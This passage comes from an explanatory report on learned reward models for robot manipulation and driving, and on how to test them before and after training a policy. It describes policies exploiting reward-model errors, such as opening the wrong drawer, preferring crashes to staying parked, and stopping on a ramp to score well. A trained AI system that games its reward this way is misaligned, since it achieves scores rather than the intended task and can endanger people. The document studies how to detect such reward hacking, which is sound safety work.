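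Missing information had the largest effect. In a separate Feeding experiment, policies succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model received information about the food, and 4% when it did not. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food information, so the reward model needed it even though the policy did not. The front-camera driving reward model of Chen and colleagues is missing information in a similar way.

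To trace these errors, Tien and colleagues checked which inputs raised the learned reward, compared it with the true reward on old and new behaviour, and measured how far the policy had moved from the training data. They then tried two remedies, and neither worked. The first, a penalty for leaving the training data, made the results worse. It relied on a network trained beforehand to recognise unfamiliar behaviour, and the policy learned to exploit that network's errors too. For the second, they collected new comparisons from the latest policy and retrained the reward model, repeating both steps 50 times. The policies remained poor even though test error stayed low, so collecting labels during training does not always help as much as it did in Pong.

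Tien and colleagues selected tasks that showed the problem, so their results do not indicate how common it is.

### A learned reward that worked on a real robot

The reward models in those tasks received lists of numbers, such as joint angles. Developers have since begun using vision-language models that take a video and a written instruction, so one reward model can score many tasks.

Most recordings of robots show successful attempts, which give a reward model little basis for recognising failure. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from successful recordings by cutting some videos short, so that the task was unfinished, and pairing others with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot.

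Two models learned to score robots' attempts at tasks from 1 to 5, using 45,072 examples that included created failures and some real ones. The larger model's average error on new tasks was 0.665 points, the lowest of the 22 models compared. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, had an error of 0.906. Training the smaller model without the created failures raised its error from 0.845 to 1.450.

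Lee and colleagues then used these rewards to train a physical WidowX robot arm on two tasks that were not in the reward model's training data. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward used in training | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person judging each attempt | 75% | 90% |

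The more accurate reward model produced the better policy in both tasks. With only 20 trials, the remaining gap to human judgement could be partly due to chance. In simulation, Lee and colleagues compared reward models at different stages of training and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it.

This seems to conflict with the results from Reacher and Feeding, where accuracy predicted little. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues compared reward models ranging from poor to good, while nearly all of the earlier models were more than 90% accurate. Accuracy can show which reward is better for training a policy on a task when the models differ widely, but it is little help in predicting what the policy will exploit when the models are all accurate and differ only slightly.

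Accuracy also depends on the task. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared the rankings of three other reward models with those of people who had watched real robots. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on 52% to 62% for using tools, which is not much better than guessing. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores as the lid approached the table.

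### Opening the wrong drawer

In experiments with the reward model Robometer, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026, *CriticHack*) found that a policy can succeed more often and also make one particular mistake more often. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026, *Robometer*) trained the reward model on more than a million trajectories, including failures. In their own experiments, it led to success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternatives.

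Luo and colleagues used Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle of three drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the upper drawer by mistake 10.9 points more often. When they trained the same policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time against wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure was still high because wrong-drawer failures made up only about 17% of all failures, and successes scored higher than the other failures about 91% of the time (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85).

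Training made both outcomes more common because both scored well above the average attempt. The table illustrates this with the earlier formula for a policy with a KL penalty, which weights each attempt by e^(β × score). It uses β = 2 and treats every attempt as if it received the average score for its outcome.

| Outcome | Average score | Share before training | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|
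| Opens the middle drawer | 0.64 | 17.2% | 29.7% |
| Opens the upper drawer instead | 0.61 | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.7% | 47.3% |

Robometer scores the correct drawer slightly higher than the wrong one, but wrong-drawer failures still increase, replacing attempts in which the robot achieves almost nothing. A developer who checked only the reward model's overall accuracy and the policy's success rate would miss the problem.

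RoboReward 8B had the same weakness. Training on it raised success by 5.9 points but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points. The WidowX drawer task could not have revealed this, because its instruction was to pull the drawer out, without specifying which one.

In another task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so decoy stacks mainly replaced correct ones. Luo and colleagues used Robometer's scores to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in the arrangement they identified, and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

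The drawer result also held on a physical Franka robot arm. Luo and colleagues trained the policies in simulation and then ran 120 real trials for each row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
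| Robometer with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The last row shows a repair. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looked as if nothing had happened. A simpler rule, which gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

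Setting a higher probability threshold for success can reduce some of a reward model's false successes. *VLAW* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether an attempt had succeeded, and reports far fewer false positives when a "yes" required a probability above 0.8. A threshold helps less when the model gives failed attempts a high probability of success. In one set of drawer experiments, Robometer's success probability passed the threshold of 0.6 in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but 73% of successes.

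Reward models for other robots fail more visibly. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated robot that had to assemble a nut. The reward from a vision-language model rose throughout training because of false positives, and the robot never completed the task.

### When the camera misses the result

Vision-language reward models can also make the mistake that people made with the grasping hand. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 systems on 1,117 videos of real robots, including views that hid the result. None of the systems could report that the view was insufficient. When asked to compare two images from a view that showed nothing of the task, most still reported progress.

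Extra cameras helped some models. Five models that accept each camera as a separate input worked better with a poor main view and two additional views than with a good main view alone.

The systems were also poor at detecting lost progress, such as when a robot knocks over a shelf it has just filled. The smaller RoboReward model detected only 4% of setbacks. One version of another model, LRM-8B, detected 75%, but 93% of its alarms were false. Yet RoboReward was among the best at identifying completed attempts. A reward model can therefore be useful for filtering recordings but unsafe to train against, because training steers the robot toward the cases the model misjudges.

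### What carries over to driving

Choosing the wrong drawer closely resembles the earlier example of a car that goes straight at a fork instead of turning right. Going straight and turning right can both score well above plans that crash or leave the road, so training with a reward model that barely distinguishes the two could make both more common. The drawer experiments are a reason to test for this in driving, but they cannot show how often it happens there.

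Changing the instruction could help here as well. A recording of a right turn becomes a failure when paired with an instruction to go straight, so nobody has to drive badly. But this method cannot supply realistic crashes. Tian and colleagues note that real failures are costly and dangerous to collect, and that developers often filter them out of the datasets they release.

Driving is harder to judge than these robot tasks because other road users react to the car, while a drawer moves only when the robot pulls it. When a car merges, a lorry driver may brake, speed up or change lanes, and whether the merge was good depends partly on that response. For the same reason, the repair that returned objects the instruction didn't name to their starting positions has no simple equivalent in driving. The route instruction doesn't mention the lorry, but the reward should also measure what happens to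 it.

Serious driving failures are also much rarer than a robot opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues measured a failure rate of about 14% over 512 attempts. If a car completed 512 merges without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 merges without a crash.

Robots can learn by trial and error because most of their mistakes do little harm. The WidowX arm needed at least 86 attempts per task, and failures such as dropping a toy monkey hurt nobody. Developers can't let cars learn by crashing on public roads, so they have to rely on recordings, simulation and test drives with someone ready to take over. A person beside the robot arm can see whether the drawer has opened, while a developer who trains a planner in simulation also has to find out whether real drivers would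 have reacted as the simulated ones did.

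## Which tests of the reward model can reveal misalignment before a policy is trained?

Developers can find many faults by scoring trajectories whose quality they already know, comparing the reward model with another reward, or changing the model's inputs and checking how the score changes. These tests take much less time and compute than training a policy, and a bad result suggests a fault in the reward model rather than in the training procedure. A good result is weaker evidence, because each test covers only the driving that developers thought to include.

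| Test | Needs | Computes | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanity checks | A few trajectories that nearly everyone ranks the same way | Their order, and the crash risk the reward accepts | Gross errors in ranking or risk | Faults on any other trajectory |
| Reward distances | A reference reward and a sample of driving | How much two rewards differ once harmless differences are gone | A model that misfits the reference | Errors in the reference, and behaviour absent from the sample |
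| Agreement with rankings | People's comparisons of trajectories | Agreement on a scale from −1 to 1 | Systematic disagreement with raters | Rare behaviour, and how serious a disagreement is |
| Inspection | The model and its inputs | Which inputs change the score | Reliance on irrelevant inputs | Faults that nobody thinks to look for |

### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for hand-written driving rewards and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

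| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the survey | Use on a neural reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, not an outcome | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more | Hard, as there are no separate terms to read |
| 2. Preference order | The reward ranks two trajectories the opposite way from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked | Yes |
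| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crash risk than people would | All 9 rewards | Yes, with care |
| 4. Loopholes | The reward encourages a pattern of bad behaviour | No catastrophic cases | Yes |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome people care about has no effect on the reward | Not counted | Yes, with matched trajectories |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Not counted | Hard, for the same reason as check 1 |
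| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the policy drove well | All 8 papers whose researchers described their process | Applies to how developers choose data and settings |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, time step or ending conditions | 9 of 10 papers | Applies to documentation |

Eight of the closely studied papers used reward shaping, because hints about good driving speed up training. None of them separated the shaping from the reward for outcomes or offered any guarantee that it was safe. One reward penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

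The second check compares a car that crashes halfway along its route with one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues estimate that under the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, a one-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 501 points, while staying parked scores 0. The reward gives about a point per metre, and its penalty for collision damage is tiny.

Developers can look for loopholes by taking a trajectory with undesirable behaviour, removing that behaviour with the smallest possible change, and scoring both versions. If the worse version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues take such trajectories from trained policies, but developers can find them before training a policy by searching for trajectories that the reward model scores highly. The wrong-way trajectories that matched correct ones in every other respect similarly tested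 whether the reward model was missing an attribute.

Checks based on trajectories need only the reward's output, so they work whether the reward is a formula or a neural network. Knox and colleagues suggest using their checks on learned rewards but expect them to provide only a partial evaluation. A hand-written formula that passes a check for one crash will usually treat similar crashes the same way, but a neural network might penalise a crash into a van and not one into a trailer, so developers need to test it on many examples of each kind of crash.

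### How much crash risk does the reward accept?

The third check finds the point at which a risky drive and a safe one have the same average return, as in the first merging example. Suppose a successful drive returns 10, staying put returns 0 and a crash returns −5. If p is the chance of success, the two options are equal when

10p − 5(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1/3. The reward therefore favours any drive with a better than one in three chance of success, even if all the other attempts end in crashes.

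Knox and colleagues convert this indifference point into a distance. They assume that crashes happen halfway along the route, so

distance per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

Here p / (1 − p) is the number of successful drives per crash, which is 0.5 in the example. At the indifference point, the car crashes once for every route length it covers.

Only two of the nine rewards ranked staying parked above crashing. Their indifference points were one crash per 1.02 kilometres and one per 0.11 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the police-reported rate for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would rank driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that estimate.

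The comparison is rough, since police reports leave out many minor collisions and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where road safety standards do not apply. But the gap is too large for either problem to matter much. The comparison implies that a drunk teenager crashes about once in 2,000 kilometres. Holding a policy to even that standard on one-kilometre trips would require a crash penalty of about 20,000 in the example reward, instead of 5.

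A large crash penalty can also cause a policy that still drives badly to learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The reward that defines the task should not depend on how well the current policy drives.

The same calculation works for PDMS. The merge behind the lorry scored 0.917. If a bolder merge scores 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it causes a crash, its average score is higher whenever its crash risk is below 8.3%. A network that reproduces PDMS perfectly has the same threshold.

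In a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores reflects only how consistently raters choose one outcome over the other, so an indifference point may carry little information about risk. If raters choose a clean merge over a scraped bumper 99% of the time, and over a fatal crash 99% of the time, the model learns the same gap for both. Its ranking could be flawless while its indifference points are absurd, so checking those points can find faults that ranking accuracy misses.

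### EPIC: measuring the distance between two rewards

Developers who have a second reward they trust can compare it with the learned reward across a whole sample of driving. Simply subtracting one from the other is misleading, because harmless rescaling can make two equivalent rewards look very different. Conversely, *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that two tiny rewards with opposite signs are almost equal but favour opposite behaviour.

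Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores harmless differences, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC. It first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ m(s′) − m(s) − γ M

Here m(s) is the reward for leaving situation s, averaged over randomly drawn actions and next situations, and M is the average of m(s) over all situations.

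To see why this works, recall that shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. If F is the average of Φ, shaping also adds γF − Φ(s) to m(s) and γF − F to M. The total change in C is then

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[γF − Φ(s′)] − [γF − Φ(s)] − γ[γF − F] = 0

Suppose a reward gives 1 point for moving from the slip road to the motorway and 0 otherwise. Shaping adds 3 points for entering the motorway and subtracts 3 for leaving it. With no discounting, and with both places equally common in the sample, the two rewards become identical:

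| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either one after removing shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the slip road | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Slip road to motorway | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Motorway to slip road | 0 | −3 | 0.25 |
| Stay on the motorway | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the sample and converts it into a Pearson distance:

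D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward does not change its EPIC distance from another reward. A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. A correlation of 0.9 gives √0.05, or 0.224, so even a high correlation can leave a noticeable distance. EPIC is a pseudometric. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this means two rewards with different values can be at distance zero.

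Comparing two reward functions directly can reveal differences that training a policy would not. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. When the agent always moved as intended, both rewards led to the same best route, so a trained policy would have shown no difference. The EPIC distance between the rewards was still 0.27, because under one of them a safer route was better if the agent could slip.

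EPIC also limits regret, provided that the sample covers what the optimised policies do:

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the reward) × D / (1 − γ)

The factor K is large if the sample rarely contains situations that those policies often reach. The limit is loose even with an ideal K of 1. With rewards of 1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200, but a distance of 0.224 gives a limit of 358. The correlation has to exceed about 0.97 for the limit to fall below 200.

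Gleave and colleagues used a deliberately bad reward called Mirage to show how much the sample matters. In a simulated maze, Mirage matched the true reward except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward for three samples, and the true return of a policy trained on each reward. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.19.

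| Reward | Random movement | Expert movement | Mixture of both | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Among the three learned rewards, the distance separated the good from the bad with every sample. Mirage looked almost perfect on expert movement because the experts never went near the remote spot. A sample of good human driving would likewise hide a fault in how the reward scores driving on the grass verge. The mixture of expert and random movement exposed Mirage because the expert movement got past the maze wall and the random movement strayed from the goal.

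### DARD: leaving out impossible transitions

EPIC calculates its averages by pairing every situation in the sample with every other one, even if a vehicle couldn't get from the first to the second. One pair might have a car on a slip road and then, half a second later, on a distant bridge facing the other way. A formula can score that jump, but a neural network was trained on nothing like it and may return almost any number.

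*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to avoid this problem. DARD uses a transition model to predict where each action leads, and averages over those predicted situations instead of random pairs. It then computes the same Pearson distance. Some of the transitions are still slightly unrealistic, but they are much closer to the network's training data.

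Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances, EPIC and DARD, on a version of the Reacher arm task. A policy trained on a reward learned from preferences had a return of 32.8, and one trained on a reward learned by regression had a return of 82.3. Under EPIC, the preference reward was nevertheless closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182), while under DARD the regression reward was closer (0.050 against 0.064), which matches the returns. In a second task, an agent had to cross a space full of bouncing balls, which resembles driving among other vehicles. The regression reward produced a good policy there, but its distance from the true reward was 0.690 under EPIC and 0.028 under DARD.

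DARD needs an accurate transition model, and its result applies only while the world behaves as that model predicts. On a road, that model has to predict other drivers as well as the car. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions earn almost the same reward, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison. That could happen with a smooth driving reward calculated ten times a second. DARD also stays near familiar transitions, so it does not test how the reward model scores the strange ones that an optimiser might reach.

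### What STARC guarantees

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC. These remove shaping and also redistribution across outcomes, the other harmless difference described earlier. One version replaces each reward with

C(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γ V(s′)]

V(s) is the average return from situation s under a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The method then divides each reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

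The two earlier rewards for a tight merge differ only in how they score a smooth merge and forced braking. On the road where both average 0, the STARC distance between them is zero. The EPIC distance can be nonzero, even though both rewards rank all policies on that road the same way. For the busier road, where the averages differ, developers have to recalculate the STARC distance, which will no longer be zero.

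Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is both sufficient and necessary for low regret. If the second reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × distance

J₁ is the average return under the first reward, and U is a constant that depends on the environment and the version of STARC. There is also a matching lower bound, so a large distance guarantees that the second reward ranks some pair of policies badly. The distance is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle θ between two rewards in the earlier explanation of over-optimisation.

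EPIC has neither property, because a reward can vary with things that no policy can affect. Suppose the true reward adds or subtracts 100 points depending on how heavy the traffic is, and 1 point depending on whether the car merges well. A learned reward has the same traffic term but the opposite sign on the merging term. The correlation between the two rewards is about 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is only 0.01, yet the learned reward scores bad merges above good ones in the same traffic. STARC removes the traffic term because the car cannot affect it, so the STARC distance is the largest possible.

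Skalse and colleagues compared measures of the distance between rewards on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. In larger environments, developers have to estimate the distance from samples, which weakens the guarantee. In the simulated Reacher arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for a reversed reward was 1.71, so the estimates ranked the rewards correctly but were too inaccurate to certify any of them.

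### The missing reference reward

All three distances compare a learned reward with a reference. In a simulated maze the reference is the true reward, but nobody can write down the true reward for real driving, which is the main reason developers learn a reward instead.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that developers train one careful proxy on a large set of human judgements and measure cheaper reward models against it. Because the EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality, a model's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the proxy plus the proxy's distance from the true reward. But in driving, the proxy's distance from the true reward, which matters most, is unknown.

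They also suggest comparing many reward models to see which ones cluster together, reasoning that methods which independently reach similar answers are more likely to be right. As with ensembles of scorers, this fails when the models share an error. Driving reward models trained on PDMS labels should cluster tightly because of errors they share.

In driving, distances between reward functions are most useful for finding reward models that fit poorly. Developers can use a simulator that provides every vehicle's position to compare a camera-based reward model with the metric it was meant to copy. A large distance shows that the model copies the metric poorly, but a small distance doesn't show whether the metric reflects what people want.

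Shaping is harmless over whole journeys but can make a trajectory scorer prefer a risky merge in a four-second plan. EPIC, DARD and STARC discard shaping, so they would give a distance of zero to two rewards that differ only in shaping, even if those rewards choose different plans. For a scorer that ranks short plans, developers should compare total scores within the same scene, with shaping included.

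### Agreement with people's rankings

People can rank trajectories even when nobody can write the true reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL (2025)* introduced the trajectory alignment coefficient, or TAC, which measures how closely a reward's ranking matches a person's. It also works when the person has ranked only some of the trajectories. For a set of compared pairs,

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

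P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs that only the reward ties, and Y counts pairs that only the person ties. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

Suppose a person states a preference on ten pairs of merges. The reward ranks seven pairs the same way as the person, ranks two the opposite way and gives both merges in the remaining pair the same score. The coefficient is (7 − 2) / √(10 × 9), or 0.53. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so 76% accuracy corresponds to 0.52. Accounting for ties is useful for driving because PDMS often gives dozens of different plans the same score.

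Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the coefficient (TAC) helps people design rewards. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. After each change of weights, all participants saw the total reward for both clips in each pair, and six also saw the TAC.

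Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group that saw the TAC and 20% of the time in the group that didn't. Participants who saw it also reported about 30% less mental workload. The groups were so small that the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work also remained slow, as participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the TAC and 50 times without it.

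The coefficient depends on which pairs people compare. A reward model can score 1 on ordinary merges and still misrank verge crossings, and one disagreement about a fatal crash counts the same as one about a slightly late lane change. The original definition also allows people to rank mixtures of outcomes, such as a merge that crashes once in a thousand attempts. These comparisons would test whether the reward model matches people's risk tolerance as well as their ranking of outcomes, although people find small probabilities hard to judge.

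### Training a reward to agree: Soft-TAC

Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a training loss called Soft-TAC. Counting agreements gives a network no gradient to follow, so they replaced the count with a smooth curve:

loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the curve rises.

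Soft-TAC differs from the usual Bradley–Terry loss on labels that the model strongly contradicts. If the model rates the rejected trajectory 5 points higher than the preferred one, the Bradley–Terry loss has a gradient of 0.99, close to its maximum. With α = 1, Soft-TAC has a gradient of about 0.0002, so the pair has almost no effect on training. This protects the model from careless labels, but it could also keep the model from learning from a correct label about a rare danger, the kind a driving reward most needs.

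Muslimani and colleagues tried both losses in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. For fast driving, they used 1,429 preferences between recorded laps, always preferring the shorter lap time, without human judgement. The reward model had to learn only one weight, for progress along the track. They then trained policies to drive all 552 cars in the game on a 13.6-kilometre circuit.

| Reward | Weight on progress | Average lap time (s) | Incomplete laps |
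|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 | 5.0 |
| Learned with the Bradley–Terry loss | 0.5 | 277.7 | 11.0 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 | 1.2 |

Progress alone could not explain some preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradients from those pairs cancelled out the gradients from the other pairs and the weight stopped rising, while Soft-TAC ignored the pairs that progress could not explain.

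For aggressive and timid styles, the researchers learned the weights for overtaking and collisions from 118 preferences between races against 19 opponents. With aggressive labels, Soft-TAC raised the overtaking weight from the default of 0.5 to 2.7 and set the collision penalty near zero. The resulting policies hit other cars and left the track more often than those trained on the default reward, but they did not finish in significantly better positions. With timid labels, Soft-TAC gave overtaking no weight and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to 2.4. Those policies collided and overtook less, and they finished further back.

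A developer could have spotted the problem with the aggressive reward from its weights alone, since a collision penalty near zero gives the policy no direct reason to avoid contact. This check was possible because the model had two adjustable weights with clear meanings. Muslimani and colleagues also trained neural reward models from people's ratings of the Reacher arm. The average return was −23.3 with Soft-TAC, −30.6 with the Bradley–Terry loss and −3.5 with the true reward, so improving agreement with people left most of the gap to the true reward.

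### Looking inside a neural reward model

A neural network's weights aren't labelled, so researchers examine how its output responds to its inputs. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions (2020)* describes three ways to do this. A saliency map shows how much the reward would change if each pixel changed slightly. An occlusion map shows how much the reward changes when part of the image is hidden. A counterfactual input is an image that researchers build by hand to test a specific idea about what the model is doing.

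In one experiment, a reward model scored each move in a small grid world from two images, one taken before the move and one after. Saliency maps showed that the model responded almost entirely to the second image. The researchers concluded that it had learned to calculate the reward differently from how they expected.

The same finding in a driving reward would be a reason to investigate further. A model whose only input is the later situation cannot apply potential shaping, so it may reward readiness to merge in a way that favours the waiting car described earlier.

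Saliency maps can miss important features when a network's output saturates. Suppose a network passes its estimate of whether a plan is safe through the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry formula. When the estimate is strongly positive, the output is close to 1 and barely moves if a pixel changes. The map may then show almost nothing at the lorry, although removing the whole lorry would change the score. The researchers therefore recommend using saliency maps to generate ideas and counterfactual inputs to test them, although the counterfactual tests take longer.

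Developers could remove a lorry from the camera image, move it closer, or change the route instruction from straight ahead to a right turn, then check that the reward model's scores for the same plans change as they should. They could also change something irrelevant, such as the lorry's colour, and check that the scores stay the same. An edited image may look unlike anything in the training data, so an odd score can result from the editing rather than from how the model treats lorries.

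Some developers use a reward model that people can read, such as a decision tree. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories (2024)* notes that this can reduce performance and favours explaining a neural model after training instead.

### Do the usual measures predict how a robot behaves?

Researchers often test reward-learning methods on simulated people, whose true rewards they know. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) examines the two kinds of measure most common in work on human–robot interaction. Parameter-based measures compare the learned weights with the true ones, usually by the angle between them. Reward-based measures give the true reward earned by a trajectory planned with the learned weights.

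In one example, a simple vehicle has to trade off path length against jerk. The simulated user gives each a weight of 0.5. Estimate A has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and estimate B has 0.6 and 0.4. Both are at the same angle from the true weights, with an alignment of 0.98 out of 1. In one scene, A's path scored −5.92 and B's scored −6.36, when the best possible score was −5.84. With a different destination, B's path had the best possible score, −3.39, and A's scored −3.56.

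The angle did not distinguish the two estimates, and the reward earned in the first scene favored the one that was worse in the second. This is partly because a gradual change in the weights can change a planner's choice abruptly. The planner may keep to one side of an obstacle over a wide range of weights and then switch to the other.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that unless the learned weights match the true ones perfectly, the worst-case loss of reward can be arbitrarily large, however close the weights are. They also prove that a nearly perfect result in one scene guarantees nothing about the result in another. These findings are compatible with the STARC guarantee because it measures loss relative to the range of returns in one environment and accounts for what policies can do there, whereas the angle between two weight vectors ignores the environment.

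A further test used randomly generated users and scenes to check how often the measures mislead. One of the three tasks was a driving simulator with features for speed, lane position, heading and distance from another car. The correlation between alignment and the reward earned averaged 0.45, and ranged from −0.39 to 0.96 depending on the user and the scene. The correlation between the reward earned in training scenes and in test scenes averaged 0.48. The order of the estimates carried over better than the amounts, with an average rank correlation of 0.76, but for some users the order did not carry over at all.

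These tasks were much simpler than real driving, and Wilde and Alonso-Mora do not estimate how many published results the problem affects. They recommend measuring the reward earned in several test scenes and choosing some adversarially, to look for the scene where the learned reward does worst. With real people the true weights are unknown, so developers have to use measures such as how well the model predicts a person's choices, and the results depend on which choices they asked about.

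## Which tests of the trained policy can reveal misalignment before release?

Some faults appear only once a policy has learned to score well. In the merging simulation, the proxy reward looked harmless until larger networks got higher scores by stopping on the ramp. Developers can find such faults by testing the trained policy before release, but each test needs something they may lack, such as a realistic simulator or an older policy they trust.

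### Scores kept out of training

A policy can learn to exploit errors in its reward, so developers need to evaluate it with a measure not used in training. The driving-direction subscore served as such a measure for planners trained on PDMS.

One extra measure covers only one behaviour. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose writing many requirements, training on some of them and holding back the rest. Each requirement consists of a loss, the situations in which to measure it, and its highest acceptable average. One requirement might limit the imitation error on ordinary roads, and another the collision rate in hazardous scenes.

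Setting a separate requirement for each type of driving situation prevents good results in one from hiding failures in another. Suppose model A copies human drivers more closely than model B on wide roads but responds worse to rare hazards. Hazards barely affect the average imitation loss, so A scores better overall even though it is far more dangerous. With a separate requirement for hazards, A would fail that requirement however well it did elsewhere.

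Although nobody can write down the true objective, people can list many requirements that follow from it, and developers can hold some of these back from training to test the policy. A policy that also meets the held-back requirements has probably learned more than how to satisfy the training criteria.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing is enough to limit the chance of accepting a misaligned policy. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and 1, and developers want to reject any policy that exceeds the loss limit by more than 0.1 on over 5% of all requirements. They draw 120 new requirements at random, test the policy on 35 new examples of each, and accept it only if it passes all 120. A policy that should be rejected then has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

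A margin of 0.1 is far too wide for collisions, since it would allow a crash rate ten percentage points above the limit. Narrowing it to 0.001 raises the number of examples needed from 35 to about 347,000 per requirement, or 42 million in total. The test can also reject a good policy, because a policy exactly at a limit may fail by chance.

To measure how much worse a policy does on new requirements than on its training requirements, developers need additional requirements to test it on. The simplest method in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's paper needs about 3,500 of them to estimate the difference in average squared violation to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A more sophisticated method needs fewer, but they prove that every method needs many in the worst case. Few developers could write thousands by hand, so they suggest having an AI system generate them, but warn that it could share the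 policy's blind spots.

The paper contains proofs but no experiments. The proofs assume that the requirements are drawn independently from a collection that represents what people want. If the collection omits wrong-way driving, a policy can pass every test and still drive the wrong way. The guarantee also applies only to a policy fixed before testing, so developers who use the results to choose between policies need new requirements for the final check.

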